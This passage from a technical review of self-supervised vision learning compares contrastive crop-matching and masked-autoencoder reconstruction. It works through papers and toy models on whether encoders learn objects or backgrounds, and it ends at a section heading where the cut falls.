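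If the cow fills a central square of side 0.5, every crop includes part of it, but about 99% of crops also include some background. A crop avoids the background only if its left and top edges both fall between 0.25 and 0.303, which has a probability of about 0.9%.

| | Cow in the corner | Cow in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Both crops touch the cow | 9% | 100% |
| Only one crop touches the cow | 42% | 0% |
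| Neither crop touches the cow | 50% | 0% |
| A crop contains background | 100% | 99% |
| Average share of a crop that the cow covers | 3% | 56% |

When the cow is in the corner, only the grass reliably appears in both views, and in 42% of pairs encoding the cow makes the views harder to match. When the cow is in the centre, it is as reliable a cue as the grass. Centring the object therefore encourages the encoder to learn the object, but doesn't discourage it from encoding the background too.

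### Training on scenes and on single objects

In *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) tested whether contrastive methods depend on object-centric data. They first measured which changes to an object leave its representation the same. An encoder that returned one vector for everything would be perfectly invariant, so their score also requires representations to differ between classes.

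They treat each number in the representation as a unit that "fires" when it passes a threshold. With ten equally common classes, they set the threshold so that the unit fires on 10% of all images, which is its global firing rate *G*. The local firing rate *L*<sub>y</sub> is the fraction of class *y*'s images, across all the changed versions, on which the unit fires. The unit's invariance for the class is *L*<sub>y</sub>/*G*. They average this over the best 10 units for each class and then over the classes, and express the result as a percentage of the maximum. For example, if the best units for "car" fire on an average of 84% of car images, including those where part of the car is hidden, the score for cars is 84.

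They compared a network trained on ImageNet labels with two contrastive methods, MoCo v2 and PIRL, trained on the same images. MoCo v2 resembles SimCLR but takes its negatives from a stored queue of earlier images. PIRL divides each crop into a three-by-three grid.

| Invariance score (%) | Partly hidden object | Change of viewpoint | Different object of the same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 80.9 | 89.5 | 66.1 |
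| MoCo v2 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| PIRL | 84.5 | 85.8 | 53.0 |

The contrastive methods did better only on partly hidden objects. This fits the idea that what the encoder learns depends on the views, since a crop often cuts off part of an object. Crops of one photograph of a cow never show that cow from another angle or a second cow. The loss also treats photographs of two different cows as a negative pair and pushes their representations apart.

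Purushwalkam and Gupta then trained MoCo v2 separately on three sets of about 118,000 images each: whole COCO scenes, single objects cropped from COCO using their bounding boxes, and a tenth of ImageNet. They tested the features with linear classifiers on the Pascal dataset, once on full images and once on crops of individual objects.

| Training images | Full Pascal images (mean average precision) | Cropped Pascal objects (mean average precision) | ImageNet (accuracy, %) |
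|---|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 | 33.6 |
| COCO objects | 59.6 | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| 10% of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 | 38.5 |

Training on scenes gave the best result on full images and the worst on cropped objects. The proposed explanation is that a model trained on scenes learns which objects and backgrounds occur together. This knowledge helps on full Pascal images, where a sofa in the picture makes a television more likely, but not on cropped objects.

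Purushwalkam and Gupta also considered other explanations. Cropped COCO objects contain far fewer pixels and less variety than the scenes, which could explain why models trained on them scored lower on full images. Those models might also do better on cropped objects merely because the training and test images look alike. To check this, the researchers selected full Pascal images containing a table or a chair but not both, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. The encoder trained on objects still scored higher, but only by 74.9 to 73.6, and the test covered just one pair of categories.

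Another possibility is that matching crops is the wrong objective even on ImageNet, and that it works because the networks are too weak to satisfy it fully. The preprint sets this explanation aside to focus on the data, and neither version of the paper tests it.

To address this, they took views from video. They used an off-the-shelf method to divide each frame into candidate regions, then followed each region through the video by matching its features from frame to frame. Two appearances of the same region formed a positive pair, alongside the usual pairs of whole frames.

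| Positive pairs | Cropped Pascal objects (mean average precision) | ImageNet (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Crops of one frame | 70.9 | 30.3 |
| Crops of two frames | 72.2 | 29.3 |
| Crops of two frames, plus tracked regions | 75.9 | 36.5 |

Most of the gain came from adding regions, since using two frames helped only slightly on Pascal and not at all on ImageNet. The score for recognising different objects of the same category also rose, from 43.8 to 48.8. This supports the view that training pairs should follow an object rather than a scene.

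### A dispute about overlap

Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, concluded instead that training on scene images does not harm contrastive learning. They also trained MoCo v2 on 118,000 images from either ImageNet or COCO, but tested it on more tasks. With a linear probe, ImageNet training was better for identifying pet breeds (68.9% against 62.6%), while COCO training was better on full Pascal images (80.9 against 75.8) and on a dataset of scenes. After fine-tuning, the COCO encoder was as good as the ImageNet one or slightly better on most tasks.

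The linear-probe results agree with those of Purushwalkam and Gupta, since in both papers training on scenes helps with scenes and hurts with single objects. The fine-tuning results are weaker evidence about what the encoder learned in pretraining.

Van Gansbeke and colleagues measured how much the crops overlap and found that default settings rarely produce crops with no overlap. When they kept the overlap small, performance after transfer to other tasks barely changed. They argue that even separate patches of one photograph share its viewpoint, colours and shapes, so a model still learns something useful by matching them.

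But overlapping crops do not necessarily share an object. In the corner-cow example, about 93% of crop pairs overlap, mostly on grass, and both crops touch the cow in only 9% of pairs. Viewpoint and colour, offered as the reason distant crops still match, are nuisance factors when the task is to recognise a cow, so the same explanation also accounts for how the model comes to encode the background.

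Their own improvement to MoCo suggests the choice of crops matters a lot. The encoder can match two large, overlapping crops using only the most distinctive thing in the picture. Adding several small crops, each covering 5% to 14% of the image, makes it use other parts too. When the encoder was trained on COCO, this raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 49.3% to 53.4%, and forcing the small crops to lie inside the large one added another 0.6 points.

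Newer methods show the same trade-off between scenes and objects. In *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, Geusen and Konukoglu (2026) trained on COCO with LeJEPA, which matches views without negatives. Taking crops around labelled objects instead of from whole scenes raised ImageNet accuracy from 47.2% to 50.3% but lowered accuracy at classifying objects within scenes from 42.6% to 38.8%. Their own method, which matches each object separately using hand-drawn outlines, reached 57.4% on ImageNet and at least 53.1% on objects within scenes. It also pastes objects into other photographs and adds a loss that separates neighbouring objects, so the outlines may not account for the whole gain. They added the pasting because crops of one scene all share its context, so cropping alone cannot keep that context out of an object's features.

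Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning*, found a similar dependence on data in DINO and iBOT, a version of DINO that also predicts masked patches. With 241,000 training images from each source, models trained with either method did much worse at robot tasks when the images were scenes than when they came from ImageNet. Across models, success at these tasks correlated at 0.72 with how well the network's attention picked out objects. However, masked autoencoders, which do not match crops, also did worse when trained on scene images, so something about those images other than mismatched crops must contribute to the drop.

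### A theorem about content and style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turned the claim that views decide what is learned into a theorem. They assume that a list of hidden variables, such as the object's shape and the colour of the light, determines every image *x*. The variables that augmentation never changes are the content *c*, and those it can change are the style *s*. A function *f* renders the image, so *x* = *f*(*c*, *s*), and the other view is *x̃* = *f*(*c*, *s̃*), with the same content and a new style.

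The encoder *g* outputs as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

The first term is small when the two views get similar outputs. *H* is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they are spread evenly over the available space. With many negatives, InfoNCE approaches a sum of this kind. By the theorem, if a smooth encoder reaches the minimum, then *g*(*x*) = *h*(*c*) for some invertible function *h*. Such an encoder discards all of the style and keeps all of the content, though possibly in a rearranged form.

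The proof has three steps:

1. Some encoder computes its outputs from the content alone and spreads them perfectly evenly. It gives both views the same output and has the highest possible entropy, so it reaches the minimum. Every other encoder at the minimum must also have both properties.
2. If an encoder's output depended on style, a change of style would sometimes give the two views different outputs. An encoder at the minimum therefore ignores style.
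3. The output now depends only on content and fills a space with as many dimensions as the content. The researchers use an earlier result to show that the mapping must be invertible, so no content is lost.

This is compatible with Robinson and colleagues' proof that an encoder can reach the lowest loss while ignoring a shared feature. Their proof assumes that one feature can fill the whole output space, which is impossible under the theorem's conditions because the output has exactly one dimension per content variable. When von Kügelgen and colleagues used too few dimensions in a simulation, the encoder learned only a mixture of the content, and with too many it also encoded some style.

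The theorem also requires that the rendering be smooth and reversible, that almost every combination of hidden variables be possible, that every style variable have some chance of changing, and that training reach the true minimum with unlimited data. Real training meets these conditions only roughly.

A larger limitation is that the theorem defines content as whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, whether or not it is useful. If cropping and recolouring leave the grass recognisable in both views, the grass is content, and the theorem predicts that an ideal encoder will keep it. The same applies to the cow if it is in both views, so the theorem, like the mutual-information argument, does not explain why an encoder would lose the object.

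The researchers tested this on computer-generated images of seven objects, including a cow, a hare and a teapot, with controlled lighting, positions and colours. They trained an encoder with InfoNCE on views made in different ways, then tried to recover each variable from the encoder's output. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and guessing the object's class at random would score about 0.14.

| How the views were made | Object class | Object colour | Background colour |
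|---|---|---|---|
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour changes | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops and colour changes | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour changes | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| New rendering with objects and lights moved | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

With small crops alone, the encoder learned the background colour perfectly and the object not at all. Adding colour changes to the crops reversed this result, even though the loss and the images stayed the same. This is probably the clearest demonstration that the choice of views can determine whether an encoder learns the background or the object.

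One result also conflicts with the theorem. Cropping does not change an object's class, so class should count as content and the encoder should have learned it from crops alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the encoder used shortcuts, and that real augmentations break the theorem's conditions, for example by changing several variables together. When they moved the objects in the rendering program instead of cropping, the encoder kept both the class and the background colour, so a shared background does not always stop an encoder from learning the object. The background in these images is also a single colour that recolouring can remove, unlike a real background such as a field.

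### When augmentation changes the object more than the background

*Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains how augmentation could favour the background even when both views contain the object. Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in the data appear over water. Cropping out a duck's bill and feet may leave a shape that could be either kind of bird, while the water around it remains recognisable.

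They treat every possible view as a point and link two points more strongly the more likely the two are to come from the same photograph. Spurious connectivity is the average strength of the links between groups with the same background but different classes, such as waterbirds over water and landbirds over water. Invariant connectivity is the same average for groups with the same class but different backgrounds.

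Their theory considers two classes and two backgrounds, with equally many images in all four combinations. Let the link between two views have strength *p* if they agree on both class and background, *b* if they agree only on background, *k* if they agree only on class, and *n* if they agree on neither. A contrastive loss that is easy to analyse then gives each image one coordinate for its background and one for its class:

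$$\text{background: } \pm\sqrt{p + b - k - n} \qquad \text{class: } \pm\sqrt{p + k - b - n}$$

If spurious connectivity *b* is greater than invariant connectivity *k*, the representation separates backgrounds more widely than classes, even though class and background are unrelated in the data. If the output could hold only one of the two coordinates, it would keep the one for background.

In this theory, the representation still encodes the class. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a classifier that maximizes the gap between classes will separate images by background, but that would happen only if background and class were correlated in the labelled data. If every combination of class and background had equally many images, a classifier that used only the background would mislabel half of them.

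Researchers estimated connectivity in real datasets by training a classifier to distinguish two groups of images and measuring its error on augmented images. More errors mean augmentation makes the groups harder to tell apart.

| Dataset (class, with its misleading feature) | Spurious connectivity (% error) | Invariant connectivity (% error) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender) | 10.4 | 3.7 |
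| Coloured MNIST (digit group, with digit colour) | 31.6 | 8.3 |
| MetaShift (cat or dog, with indoors or outdoors) | 16.3 | 13.6 |
| Waterbirds (bird type, with land or water) | 25.3 | 11.2 |

Spurious connectivity was higher in all four. But the measure cannot separate the effect of augmentation from the difficulty of the classes, since bird types may be harder to tell apart than land and water. The researchers also trained their encoders without the usual colour changes, which von Kügelgen and colleagues had found essential for learning the object. Including them might have changed the results, particularly for the coloured digits.

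Results from Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that balancing how often each background occurs with each class in the training images does not help much while the augmentations stay the same, although it should if those frequencies caused the problem. They tried three ways of balancing the images for SimSiam, a method that matches views without negatives, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is a linear probe's accuracy on the combination of class and background it handles worst. Repeating images from rare combinations raised this accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA but lowered it by 19.4 points on a version of CIFAR-10 with coloured lines added to the photographs. On Waterbirds, the three balancing methods changed it by between −0.3 and +3.0 points.

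LateTVG, a proposed remedy, changes the encoder instead of the images. One view of an image goes through the normal encoder, and the other goes through a copy in which the smallest weights in the later layers are set to zero. Training then matches the two outputs. The researchers hypothesize that removing these weights erases what the network has learned about rare combinations, such as landbirds over water, so that training emphasizes those images more. LateTVG requires no labels and no knowledge of which feature is misleading.

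| Worst-group accuracy (%) | SimCLR | SimCLR with LateTVG | SimSiam | SimSiam with LateTVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 45.5 | 59.3 | 42.3 | 79.6 |
| Waterbirds | 43.8 | 55.4 | 48.3 | 56.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with coloured lines | 36.5 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 61.4 |
| CelebA | 76.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 83.1 |
| Coloured MNIST | 81.7 | 83.8 | 80.7 | 83.1 |

LateTVG improved every result, but some of the encoders were poor before it was applied. On Waterbirds, ordinary SimSiam's accuracy averaged only about 52% over all groups, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also acknowledge that the datasets are small by the standards of self-supervised learning.

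They also tested LateTVG on 15 ImageNet classes for which models tend to rely heavily on the surroundings. A linear probe on ordinary SimSiam features correctly classified 79.5% of the original images and 53.5% of the images after the researchers painted over the object and its outline. With the mildest version of LateTVG, these figures were 78.0% and 51.1%. So the encoder had learned a great deal about backgrounds, and this version of LateTVG removed only a little of that information.

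### Large crops in DINO

Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, provide the most detailed recent evidence on crops. They retrained DINO-style models on ImageNet more than 20 times, changing one part of the method at a time. The usual method matches two large "global" crops, each covering at least 32% of the image, and eight small "local" crops.

They measured classification with a nearest-neighbour test. They also measured semantic correspondence by taking a marked point in one photograph, such as a cat's left ear, and searching another cat photograph for the patch with the most similar features. The score is the percentage of matches close to the correct point.

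| Training views and loss | Classification (%) | Semantic correspondence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two global and eight local crops, with masked patch prediction | 80.4 | 42.5 |
| Two global and eight local crops | 79.1 | 32.0 |
| Two global crops | 72.4 | 31.2 |
| One global and eight local crops | 47.0 | 10.6 |
| The same crop with different colours and blur | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| Crops of different photographs of the same class | 31.0 | 7.3 |
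| Masked patch prediction only | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Two global crops were enough to produce most of the correspondence between object parts. Local crops improved classification but barely affected correspondence, and masked patch prediction helped only when combined with matching. When both views used the same crop, classification and correspondence scores fell sharply. Sunagad and colleagues conclude that the essential part of training is matching two large, differently placed views of the same photograph.

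Changing the views while keeping the loss the same moved classification accuracy between 22% and 79%, which supports the general claim that the views matter. But accuracy fell to 31.0% when the model was trained to match two photographs of the same class. Such photographs share the kind of object and usually not the background, so if only the shared content mattered, matching them should be an ideal way to learn object identity. What the views share therefore cannot be all that matters, at least in DINO-style training, and it is unclear why this version did so badly.

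The best crop size also depended on the task. When both crops covered a fixed share of the image, classification was best at 40%, semantic correspondence at 60%, and matching points on the same object from different angles at 72%. Depth estimation, pose estimation, tracking and segmentation also did best at 60% or more.

All of these models learned from ImageNet. A square crop covering at least 32% of an image always includes its centre, where ImageNet's objects usually are, so both crops in nearly every pair of global crops would have included the object. The study did not repeat the experiments on images of scenes, such as those in COCO, or measure how much the features depend on the background.

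## The view that reconstructing pixels spends capacity on the wrong features

A masked autoencoder's frozen features are poor for recognition. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) put its ImageNet accuracy at roughly 70% before fine-tuning and 84% after. Neither the contrastive loss nor mismatched crops can explain this weakness, because a masked autoencoder has no second view to match. Balestriero and LeCun attribute the gap to training the model to reproduce pixels. Most of the variation in pixel values comes from broad areas of colour and brightness, so the model learns those first, even if fainter details identify the object.

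### Every hidden patch counts equally

The MAE loss gives every hidden patch the same weight. If a cow covers a quarter of the photograph, about 37 of the 147 hidden patches show the cow, and the other 110 show grass, fence and sky. Lowering the average error on background patches by a given amount therefore reduces the loss about three times as much as the same improvement on cow patches.

Sick, Engel and colleagues (2024), in *Attention-Guided Masked Autoencoders For Learning Image Representations*, tested giving the object more weight in the reconstruction loss. They multiplied each patch's error by exp(*m*/τ), where *m* is close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere. At the starting value of τ, 0.75, an object patch counts up to 3.8 times as much as a background patch. This would raise the cow's share of the total weight from 25% to about 56%. They increased τ during training, which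 weakens the emphasis on the object.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, 800 passes through the data | 73.5 | 52.8 |
| With extra weight on objects | 74.4 | 56.2 |
| MAE, 1,600 passes | 75.1 | 50.9 |
| With extra weight on objects | 75.9 | 59.0 |

The linear probe gained less than one point, so a classifier could already recover the class almost as well from features trained with the ordinary loss. The nearest-neighbour test improved much more, by 8.1 points after the longer training. That test compares whole vectors, whereas a linear probe can ignore information irrelevant to the class, so the extra weight seems mainly to have made the object more prominent in the features. Sick and colleagues also found the encoder more robust to varying backgrounds. However, their object maps came from a method built on a DINO encoder, so some of the gain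 may reflect what DINO had already learned.

### What a short code keeps

The share of the image that an object covers is only part of the argument. The rest concerns variance, and a linear autoencoder is the easiest place to see it. An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from that code. Let *x* be an image written as a list of pixel values, with the average image subtracted, and let the code be a single number. The encoder picks a direction *w* of length 1 and records *w*ᵀ*x*, the image's position along that direction. The decoder returns *w*(*w*ᵀ*x*). By Pythagoras' theorem, the average squared error is

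$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - w(w^\top x) \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\,(w^\top x)^2$$

The first term on the right is the total variance of the data, which the model cannot change. The second is the variance along *w*, so the error is smallest when *w* is the direction in which images vary most. If the code can hold *K* numbers, the best code records each image's coordinates along the *K* directions of largest variance, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds without using labels.

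Suppose each image has only two features, which are uncorrelated. The background has variance 9, and the object has variance 1 and completely determines the class. If the code has room for one feature, keeping the background explains 90% of the variance, and keeping the object explains 10%. A direction at angle θ to the background explains 1 + 8cos²θ of the 10 units of variance, so mixing in any of the object makes the reconstruction worse, and the model keeps only the background. If the two features are independent, a probe on that code can do no better than guessing the class.

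Which feature the model keeps depends on contrast. If the object's contrast were four times as strong, its variance would be 16 and the model would keep it instead, even though it would be no more useful for recognition. The model also drops a feature only because the code is too small, and a code that held two numbers would keep both.

Even an autoencoder with enough capacity for both the background and the object learns the object later. When a linear autoencoder starts with very small weights, gradient descent makes each feature's weight grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to that feature's variance. In the example, by the time the background's weight has grown by a factor of 100, the object's weight has grown by a factor of only about 1.7.

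### Recognition without most of the variance

Balestriero and LeCun tested whether real photographs resemble this example. They applied PCA to TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, and kept only some of the components in every image. They trained and tested a small supervised network on the filtered images. The network reached 45% accuracy with the top components, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which hold only 20%. The two sets overlap, because their shares of the variance add up to more than 100%.

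The top components mostly carry colour and large, blurred shapes, while the bottom ones carry edges and fine detail. A photograph reduced to its bottom components looks grey and faint, but a person can often still recognise the object.

They also measured the mismatch directly. A linear encoder *V* feeds two linear readouts, *W*, which predicts the label *y*, and *Z*, which reconstructs the image. The combined loss is

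$$\lVert W V x - y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert Z V x - x \rVert^2$$

summed over the images. At λ = 0 the solution is ordinary least-squares prediction of the labels, and as λ grows it approaches PCA. The two tasks agree perfectly only if the directions that best predict the labels are also those with the largest variance. For partial agreement, Balestriero and LeCun calculate how much of the label information a linear classifier can recover from the top *k* components, on a scale from 0 to 1.

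On images without backgrounds, this score was already high when the code was a fifth as long as the input. It was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but 10 classes instead of 100. On TinyImageNet, it rose only in proportion to *k*. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution all worsen the mismatch. But datasets with and without backgrounds differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the background.

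The TinyImageNet results also suggest a milder conclusion than the paper's title does. If the score rises in proportion to *k*, each component adds about the same amount of label information, whatever its variance. The top components are then no worse than the others, but a short code holds only a few components. The 45% accuracy is also far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. Because variance falls steeply from one component to the next, the bottom set probably also has the advantage of containing many more components than the top set.

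Each principal component is a pattern across the whole image, so none corresponds to "the background" or "the object". The experiment shows that pixel error favours broad colour over fine detail, which is related to, but not the same as, favouring grass over cows. Fine texture, like edges, has low variance, so a code chosen for variance alone would lose both. The argument may therefore conflict with the suggestion in *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* that reconstructing pixels can make a model prioritise textures and local details.

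The prediction about timing also held in deep networks. Balestriero and LeCun trained nonlinear autoencoders, both convolutional and fully connected, and tracked the reconstruction error for each principal component during training. The networks learned the top components first and the bottom ones far more slowly. This fits the observation that a masked autoencoder's ImageNet accuracy is still rising after 1,600 passes through the data. Reconstructions can look good long before the features are at their best, because the remaining pixel error is small.

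### Adding noise to the input

A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged image and has to restore the original. The damage can be, for example, masking or random Gaussian noise added to every pixel. Balestriero and LeCun prove that in a linear model, adding Gaussian noise does not change which features the code keeps.

The reason is short. Suppose a feature has variance *v* and the noise adds variance *a* to it. The best linear estimate of the clean value multiplies the noisy value by *v*/(*v* + *a*), and this reduces the error by

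$$\frac{v^2}{v + a}$$

Gaussian noise of this kind adds the same *a* to every feature, and the expression always increases with *v*, so the ranking of the features never changes. In the example, noise of variance 1 gives the background a score of 8.1 and the object 0.5. Noise of variance 100 reduces the scores to 0.74 and 0.01, but the background still scores higher.

Masking can change the ranking, because a model has to predict a hidden pixel from other pixels. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) shows that masking makes a linear model favor correlations between pixels instead of total variance. Balestriero and LeCun also derive the linear solution for masking, and use it to calculate the agreement between reconstruction and classification on several datasets. Masking improved the agreement on CIFAR-100, mostly for short codes. On a dataset of Arabic digits, where agreement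 was already high, every form of masking except hiding single pixels reduced it. The best patch size also varied between datasets, so it would be hard to choose without labels. Even so, Balestriero and LeCun credit masking with raising the MAE's ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74%.

### When the background is weak or strong

Gaussian noise fails because it disturbs the background and the object equally. An augmentation that mostly disturbs the background could work better. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* derives how much of such augmentation each family of methods needs.

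In this model, the data consist of useful and irrelevant features, which occupy separate directions. Augmentation adds random variation along the same directions. The reconstruction method recovers the original image from an augmented one. The joint-embedding method uses a linear encoder *W* and minimises the average squared distance between *Wx*₁ and *Wx*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two views of an image. To prevent collapse, it also requires the outputs to be uncorrelated and to each have variance 1.

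Both problems have exact solutions. For a feature with variance *v* to which augmentation adds variance *a*, they reduce to a score, and the encoder keeps the features with the highest scores:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v^2}{v+a} \qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+a}$$

The joint-embedding score is the fraction of the variation among views that comes from the images rather than the augmentation. A feature's size does not affect this score because the encoder rescales every output to the same variance. The reconstruction score is the same fraction multiplied by *v*, so it favors large features.

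Suppose the object has variance *v* and augmentation adds *a* to it, while the background has variance *u*. The encoder has room for one feature. To make it keep the object, augmentation has to add more than the following variance to the background:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{u^2(v+a)}{v^2} - u \qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{ua}{v}$$

With *v* = 1 and *a* = 1, these conditions give very different results for a strong and a weak background.

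| Variance of the background | Added variance needed, reconstruction | Added variance needed, joint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | More than 153 | More than 9 |
| 0.1 | None | More than 0.1 |

The two requirements are equal when *u* = *v*. Reconstruction has the lower requirement when the irrelevant feature is weaker than the useful one, and joint embedding has the lower requirement when the irrelevant feature is stronger. The paper proves this for any number of features, provided the irrelevant ones are all weak enough or all strong enough. It recommends joint embedding for most real data, where irrelevant features such as backgrounds are rarely negligible.

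Joint embedding can also encode the background. If augmentation changes the object but not the background, the background gets the maximum score of 1 and the encoder keeps it, as in Tian and colleagues' moving-digit experiment. Unlike in supervised learning, collecting more images does not remove the requirement for either method.

### Tests of the theory

The researchers first checked these results with linear models on handwritten digits. They reduced the images to 50 principal components, added 50 components of noise, and measured how much the noise reduced a linear probe's performance. As predicted, reconstruction performed well under weak noise whatever the augmentation, and joint embedding performed better under strong noise. They found the same pattern on images of clothing and Japanese characters, and on measurements of gene activity in single cells.

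The deep-network experiments used three methods, each trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet after the images had been damaged in one of three ways, at different severities.

| Linear-probe accuracy, mildest to most severe (%) | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 66.7 to 58.7 | 67.2 to 56.4 | 70.1 to 63.8 | 12.4 |
| DINO | 68.7 to 60.2 | 67.6 to 59.0 | 69.4 to 64.9 | 10.5 |
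| MAE | 64.9 to 46.8 | 61.6 to 44.8 | 64.1 to 51.3 | 25.1 |

The masked autoencoder lost about twice as much accuracy as DINO and BYOL. The comparison with DINO is more useful because both models used the same vision transformer, while BYOL used a convolutional network. The direction of the result fits the theory, but the theory assumes that irrelevant features leave the useful ones intact, and pixelation and blur remove detail from the object as well as the background. DINO's and BYOL's usual augmentations also include blurring, which resembles some of this damage. By the theory's logic, that gave them an advantage unrelated to whether a model is trained to reconstruct pixels.

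Further experiments support the claim about matching augmentation to the irrelevant feature. The researchers added artificial fog to CIFAR-10 photographs and trained SimCLR on them, with and without extra random fog in the views. When the fog in the data was fairly heavy, the extra fog raised accuracy from 49.0% to 67.1%. Across 16 kinds of damage at five strengths, adding the same kind of damage to the views helped SimCLR in 67.5% of cases. They did not run this test on a masked autoencoder, so it is stronger evidence about joint embedding than about reconstruction.

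### How far the linear results carry

Balestriero and LeCun prove that the linear analysis also holds for a powerful nonlinear encoder if the decoder is linear. A linear decoder with a code of *K* numbers can only produce images in a *K*-dimensional subspace, and PCA gives the best such subspace no matter how the encoder computes the code. They prove the same for any decoder at the start of training. Neither result covers a fully trained masked autoencoder, whose decoder is a nonlinear transformer.

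A masked autoencoder also lacks the narrow bottleneck of the example. A standard base-sized vision transformer outputs 768 numbers for every patch, as many as the patch has pixel values, so in principle the encoder has room to describe both the cow and the grass. Lack of space therefore cannot be the whole reason a masked autoencoder's frozen features are poor. A more plausible reason is that the model learns low-variance details late, which can happen even without a short code.

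The PCA result does not transfer directly to masked training, even when the network is linear. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) shows that a linear masked autoencoder and an ordinary linear autoencoder have the same best solutions if pixels are correlated only within a patch, but in photographs pixels are also correlated across patches.

Nonlinear networks can also learn features that have no extra variance. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) constructed data with two hidden factors. The first has extra variance, so PCA finds it. The second has no extra variance and is uncorrelated with the first, but still depends on it. For example, it might be high whenever the first is far from its average in either direction. A linear autoencoder misses the second factor completely,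 but one with a single nonlinear unit can recover both if the nonlinear function is suitable.

The nonlinear autoencoder had the higher reconstruction error on new data, even though its features were better. This supports Balestriero and LeCun's claim that pixel error is a poor guide to the quality of features, but weakens their claim that a model trained on pixel error must neglect features with little variance. The result holds only when the hidden factor depends on a visible one, so it would not apply to an object unrelated to anything else in the picture.

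Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from real images in *From Pixels to Components*. Their autoencoder hides a random set of principal components instead of patches and predicts them from the rest. A linear model could learn nothing from this task, because principal components are uncorrelated, but a small vision transformer learned more from it than from ordinary masking. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 15.5% with the best-tuned MAE to 22.5% on TinyImageNet, and from 50.7% to 59.0% on CIFAR-10.

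These scores are low, and the images were at most 64 pixels wide, so the advantage may not hold for full-sized models. But the model still predicted pixel values, expressed as components, and changing which part of the image it had to predict was enough to improve its features. This makes it harder to blame the pixel target alone.

### Equal error, unequal accuracy

If recognition depends on details that barely affect the pixel error, two models could reconstruct equally well but differ widely in how well they support recognition. Balestriero and LeCun trained such pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. One model in each pair learned only to reconstruct, while the other's encoder was also trained to separate the classes, using a classifier attached to its code. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.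 The gap was also large with a nonlinear probe, so storing the class in a form that a linear probe cannot read does not fully explain the weaker models' lower accuracy.

The better model shows that a large enough code can support both reconstruction and recognition. The pixel loss allows an encoder to represent the object well but does little to encourage this. Robinson and colleagues proved something similar about InfoNCE.

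*The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, a Brown University senior thesis by Ghandikota, extended this experiment to masked autoencoders, with 586 training runs on Imagenette using two sizes of encoder and five decoders. The training loss was the reconstruction error plus a classification loss multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight trains the encoder to separate the classes, a negative weight trains it to confuse them, and a weight of zero gives an ordinary masked autoencoder.

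Among models with nearly equal reconstruction error, probe accuracy varied by 55.6 to 64.9 percentage points, depending on the encoder and decoder. The rank correlation between error and accuracy was weak, between about −0.2 and 0.2, so choosing the model with the lowest error would be a poor way to get the best features. A smaller set of runs on 100 ImageNet classes gave a similar spread of about 50 to 60 points.

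Almost all of that spread comes from the labels. Models with a strongly positive weight reached 73% to 75%, while those with a strongly negative weight reached 9% to 11%. According to the thesis's main account of the results, models trained without labels also reached only 9% to 11%, which is about chance for ten classes. However, one caption places them between the other two groups.

Chance accuracy would be strange for ordinary masked autoencoders. He and colleagues' models do far better on 1,000 classes, and even the weaker autoencoders of Balestriero and LeCun reached about 50% on these ten. Ghandikota trained a linear classifier jointly with each encoder. If the reported accuracy came from that classifier, it would have been untrained when the weight was zero, which would explain the result without any fault in the features. Either way, the 55-to-65-point range measures how far labels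 can push an encoder without changing its pixel error, not how much masked autoencoders trained only on pixels differ from one another.

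## The view that masking makes reconstruction learn structure

Defenders of masked reconstruction argue that predicting hidden patches makes a model learn how the parts of a scene fit together. For example, recognising that a visible head and legs belong to a cow helps the model restore the cow's missing shoulder. If so, masking could correct the preference for high-variance features that Balestriero and LeCun attribute to pixel reconstruction.

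### Hiding three quarters of the image

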